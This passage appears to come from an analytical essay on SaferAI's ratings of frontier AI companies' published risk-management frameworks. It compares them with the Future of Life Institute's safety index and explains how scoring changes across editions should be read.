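TIME appears to have been the only outlet to do its own reporting on the October 2024 grades, while other sites reposted its article. Chow's article opened by saying that some of the top AI labs "suffer from inadequate safety measures" and that xAI was the worst offender. TIME corrected the article the same day to make clear that SaferAI had done no red teaming itself, but the article still opens that way. The opening goes further than the grades, which cover only what the companies had published.

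Yoshua Bengio, who had also welcomed the Seoul commitments, endorsed the ratings in a statement that Chow quotes. He wrote that we can't let companies "grade their own homework", which is a good reason to have outside graders. He also hoped the ratings would "guarantee the safety" of the companies' models, but grading published documents can't do that.

Chow quotes none of the six companies, and none of them seems to have replied publicly to the first edition. SaferAI published a second edition on 17 July 2025, the same day as a broader report from the Future of Life Institute. The second edition got more coverage than the first, including articles in TIME, Semafor and MLex (*AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find*, 2025). Google DeepMind told TIME that the two reports did not take all of its safety efforts into account. Anthropic did not immediately respond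 to TIME's request for comment.

Google DeepMind's statement fits the second edition much better than the first. In 2024 SaferAI counted research papers, which Google DeepMind publishes in large numbers, and in 2025 it stopped counting them.

### Objections to the ratings

The most common objection is that the grades measure what companies disclose more than what they do. Campos partly accepted this for Google DeepMind, telling TIME that the company had done some good safety research but scored low because it made few solid commitments. Campos also criticised the company for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information, another failure of disclosure.

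Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reply that companies have little reason to keep non-sensitive plans private. They add that gaps in a published framework may reflect gaps inside the company, since a safety team that cannot get a promise into a public document may also lack influence over decisions about risk. That is plausible, but strong promises are weaker evidence about a company's practice than gaps are. Companies outside the five leading developers have the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria that SaferAI now uses, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

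Two events in 2025 show that a company's grade can diverge from its conduct. In May, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed a commitment to protect models of that level against insider threats, which contributed to its lower score in July. xAI had promised in its framework to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. xAI lost no points for this because the ratings cover only frameworks. Campos suspected that Anthropic had found its commitment harder to meet than it admitted, but said in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), a talk about the EU's rules, that Anthropic was right to change the commitment rather than violate it. By that standard, Anthropic behaved better than xAI even though its score fell.

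A commenter on SaferAI's announcement questioned its focus on leading companies. The commenter expected risk from the open-source community to grow faster than risk from any responsible company, partly because people could use open models to help create biological weapons. On this view, much of the danger from a company such as Meta comes from how much it helps open developers catch up, and the same harms might follow a few years later even if every leading company behaved responsibly.

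The first edition rated Meta and Mistral AI, which both release model weights, "very weak", but it could not grade the many people who download a model and retrain it. The later method covers even less, because Stelling and colleagues graded only companies with a published framework. That leaves out Mistral AI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company can now avoid a bad grade by publishing nothing, whereas xAI received a 0 for doing so in 2024.

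The Future of Life Institute grades Mistral AI and placed it last in 2026. Mistral replied that the institute's framework did not suit the company's approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral could make the same complaint about SaferAI's containment criteria, which a developer that releases its model weights can hardly meet. Still, losing control over those weights is a real risk.

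SaferAI's work for companies also raises a question about its independence. Campos mentioned in the same talk that SaferAI advises companies and co-wrote the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 then came third of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, with 25%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and scored highest on risk committees and external audits. This could happen without bad faith, since people who know which practices earn points will naturally recommend them.

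This conflict does not affect the first edition, which did not cover G42. SaferAI discloses its work for G42 in a footnote and publishes its reasons for each score, so outsiders can check whether it scored G42 generously. Still, SaferAI's own staff did all the scoring and reviewing. SaferAI could easily have removed the doubt by asking someone else to score G42.

### A second opinion from the Future of Life Institute

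The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* came out on 11 December 2024. It covers five of the companies in SaferAI's first edition, with the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in place of Mistral AI. Seven reviewers, including Bengio, graded the companies in six domains, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

This table converts SaferAI's first scores to percentages. Google DeepMind's percentage is an estimate based on Semafor's statement that the company scored twice as high as Meta.

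| Company | SaferAI, October 2024 | Future of Life Institute, December 2024 (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44%, later 38% | 2.13 | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 1.55 | 20% |
| OpenAI | not reported | 1.32 | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 0.65 | 22% |
| xAI | 0% | 0.75 | 18% |

Anthropic came first in both sets of grades from 2024. Google DeepMind came second in both, since TIME reports that OpenAI did not overtake it for second place in SaferAI's ratings until July 2025.

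Meta and xAI swapped places, but xAI's lead in the index is 0.10 points and comes from a single domain, transparency and communication, where it scored 2.23 and Meta scored 0. Without that domain, Meta would average 0.80 and xAI 0.45.

That domain covered a company's public stance on AI risk as well as its disclosures. Reviewers praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. They marked Meta down because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed concerns about extreme risks, and its lobbying against safety regulation also worried them. xAI answered the institute's survey, while Meta only pointed to material it had already published. Companies that did not engage with the survey lost a grade step in this domain, which may have mattered because the gap was so small.

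SaferAI graded none of these things. On subjects closer to SaferAI's criteria, the reviewers gave Meta 1.50 and xAI 0 for risk assessment, and gave both companies 0.35 for safety frameworks. The two organisations therefore ranked Meta and xAI differently because they chose to grade different things, not because they disagreed about how well the companies manage risk.

SaferAI may have missed some of what companies were doing because it used only public documents. In the survey, xAI told the institute that it had worked with two outside firms, Surge and Scale, to test for dangerous capabilities before release, so xAI may have been doing more than its 0 from SaferAI reflects. The reviewers had this answer and still gave xAI 0 for risk assessment, noting that it had not published any substantive tests from before release.

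The two sets of grades are less independent than they look. In its evidence on dangerous-capability tests, the institute listed xAI as having no information available and cited Chow's article about SaferAI's grades as the source. By July 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues, the institute was also using SaferAI's ratings as evidence on safety frameworks. This reliance on SaferAI's work explains some of the agreement that Semafor noted that month between the two organisations' findings.

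Meta has since passed xAI in the institute's index as well, rising from sixth place to fourth in the July 2026 edition while xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Reading scores across editions

In July 2025, SaferAI replaced its scale of 0 to 5 with percentages and adopted 65 criteria. It also added governance as a fourth dimension and assessed only the companies' safety frameworks. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 10% if it barely does, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough treatment.

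SaferAI then combines these scores using fixed weights. In open-ended red teaming, for example, the company's own work counts for 70% of the score and work by outsiders for 30%, so a framework that scores 10% on the first and 0% on the second gets 7%. Open-ended red teaming is a fifth of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so even a perfect score would add only 5 percentage points to the total.

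Under the new method, defining a quantitative risk tolerance, the demand SaferAI pressed hardest in 2024, is worth 7 percentage points of the total score. It counts for 80% of the part on setting a tolerance, which makes up 35% of risk analysis, and risk analysis is 25% of the total (0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25). A company could therefore meet this demand in full and still get a low grade.

Converting the 2024 scores to percentages doesn't make them comparable with later ones. Anthropic's 2.2 becomes 44% and its revised 1.9 becomes 38%, compared with 35% in July 2025. SaferAI told TIME that some of the differences between editions come from its more detailed method. Anthropic's score also fell partly because the company dropped a commitment on insider threats, but no one outside SaferAI can say how much of the decline this explains.

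Adding governance to the ratings probably made Anthropic's decline look smaller. Anthropic scored 49% on governance, its best dimension, and averaged about 30% on the other three if all four count equally, as the published weights suggest. Its score would therefore have fallen further from 38% if SaferAI had kept leaving governance out. This does not mean that Anthropic's risk management became that much worse, because SaferAI had also stopped counting the company's research papers and system cards.

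Meta's rise from 14% to 22% understates how much changed. Meta had no framework in October 2024, so its first score came entirely from other documents, which the second edition ignored. Under the 2025 rules, there would have been nothing to grade for Meta in 2024, or for xAI, which rose from 0% to 18%.

Meta and xAI had both published frameworks in the meantime. xAI's is dated February 2025, within the six months Campos had hoped for. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute later called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive. They noted that its thresholds are based on outcomes, meaning the harm a model could lead to, but thought it required safeguards too late and didn't make clear who makes decisions. They credited xAI for setting numerical thresholds but criticised it for covering few risks and not explaining what would happen if a model crossed a threshold.

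In the August 2025 talk, Campos praised Meta for describing in its framework the risk scenarios it was worried about, which SaferAI had wanted companies to do from the start. Campos said other companies almost never did this. Meta had the highest score of the twelve companies on risk analysis, at 30%.

The two companies had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025, so they might well have done so without SaferAI's low grades, though the grades may have helped.

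MLex reported in July 2025 that AI developers were generally improving their risk management. SaferAI's ratings are weak evidence for this. They show that Meta and xAI had written down plans, but for companies that already had frameworks, the score changes reflect both changes in the companies' policies and changes in the rating method.

### Twelve companies on one scale

Stelling and colleagues applied the new criteria to the twelve frameworks available in October 2025. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 35% for Anthropic, with a median of 18.5%. A revised version from March 2026, the closest thing to a 2026 edition of the ratings, gives a range of 8% to 34% and a median of 18%.

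In the paper, Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores are to be expected, because risk management is a young field in AI and less mature than in other high-risk industries. This helps explain why no company came near 100%, but it is a weaker explanation for the typical company's score. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 51% in the revised version, nearly three times the median. They add that a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

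Companies had done better before in at least one area, looking for unknown risks. Eight of the twelve scored 0% on this, and the other four scored 10%. In its 2023 framework, which SaferAI graded in the first edition, OpenAI had promised a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but its current framework scored 0%.

SaferAI intends to keep this method fixed, so changes in a company's score should now be easier to interpret. Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, but the third version of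 its framework refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Both companies lost points on the affected criteria.

These changes may reflect lessons learned, or the companies may have changed only what they disclose. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell which, because neither company gave a clear justification. They contrast this with Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause and explained at length why.

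Anthropic's 34% in the revised paper is a grade for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, so it does not reflect that change. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.
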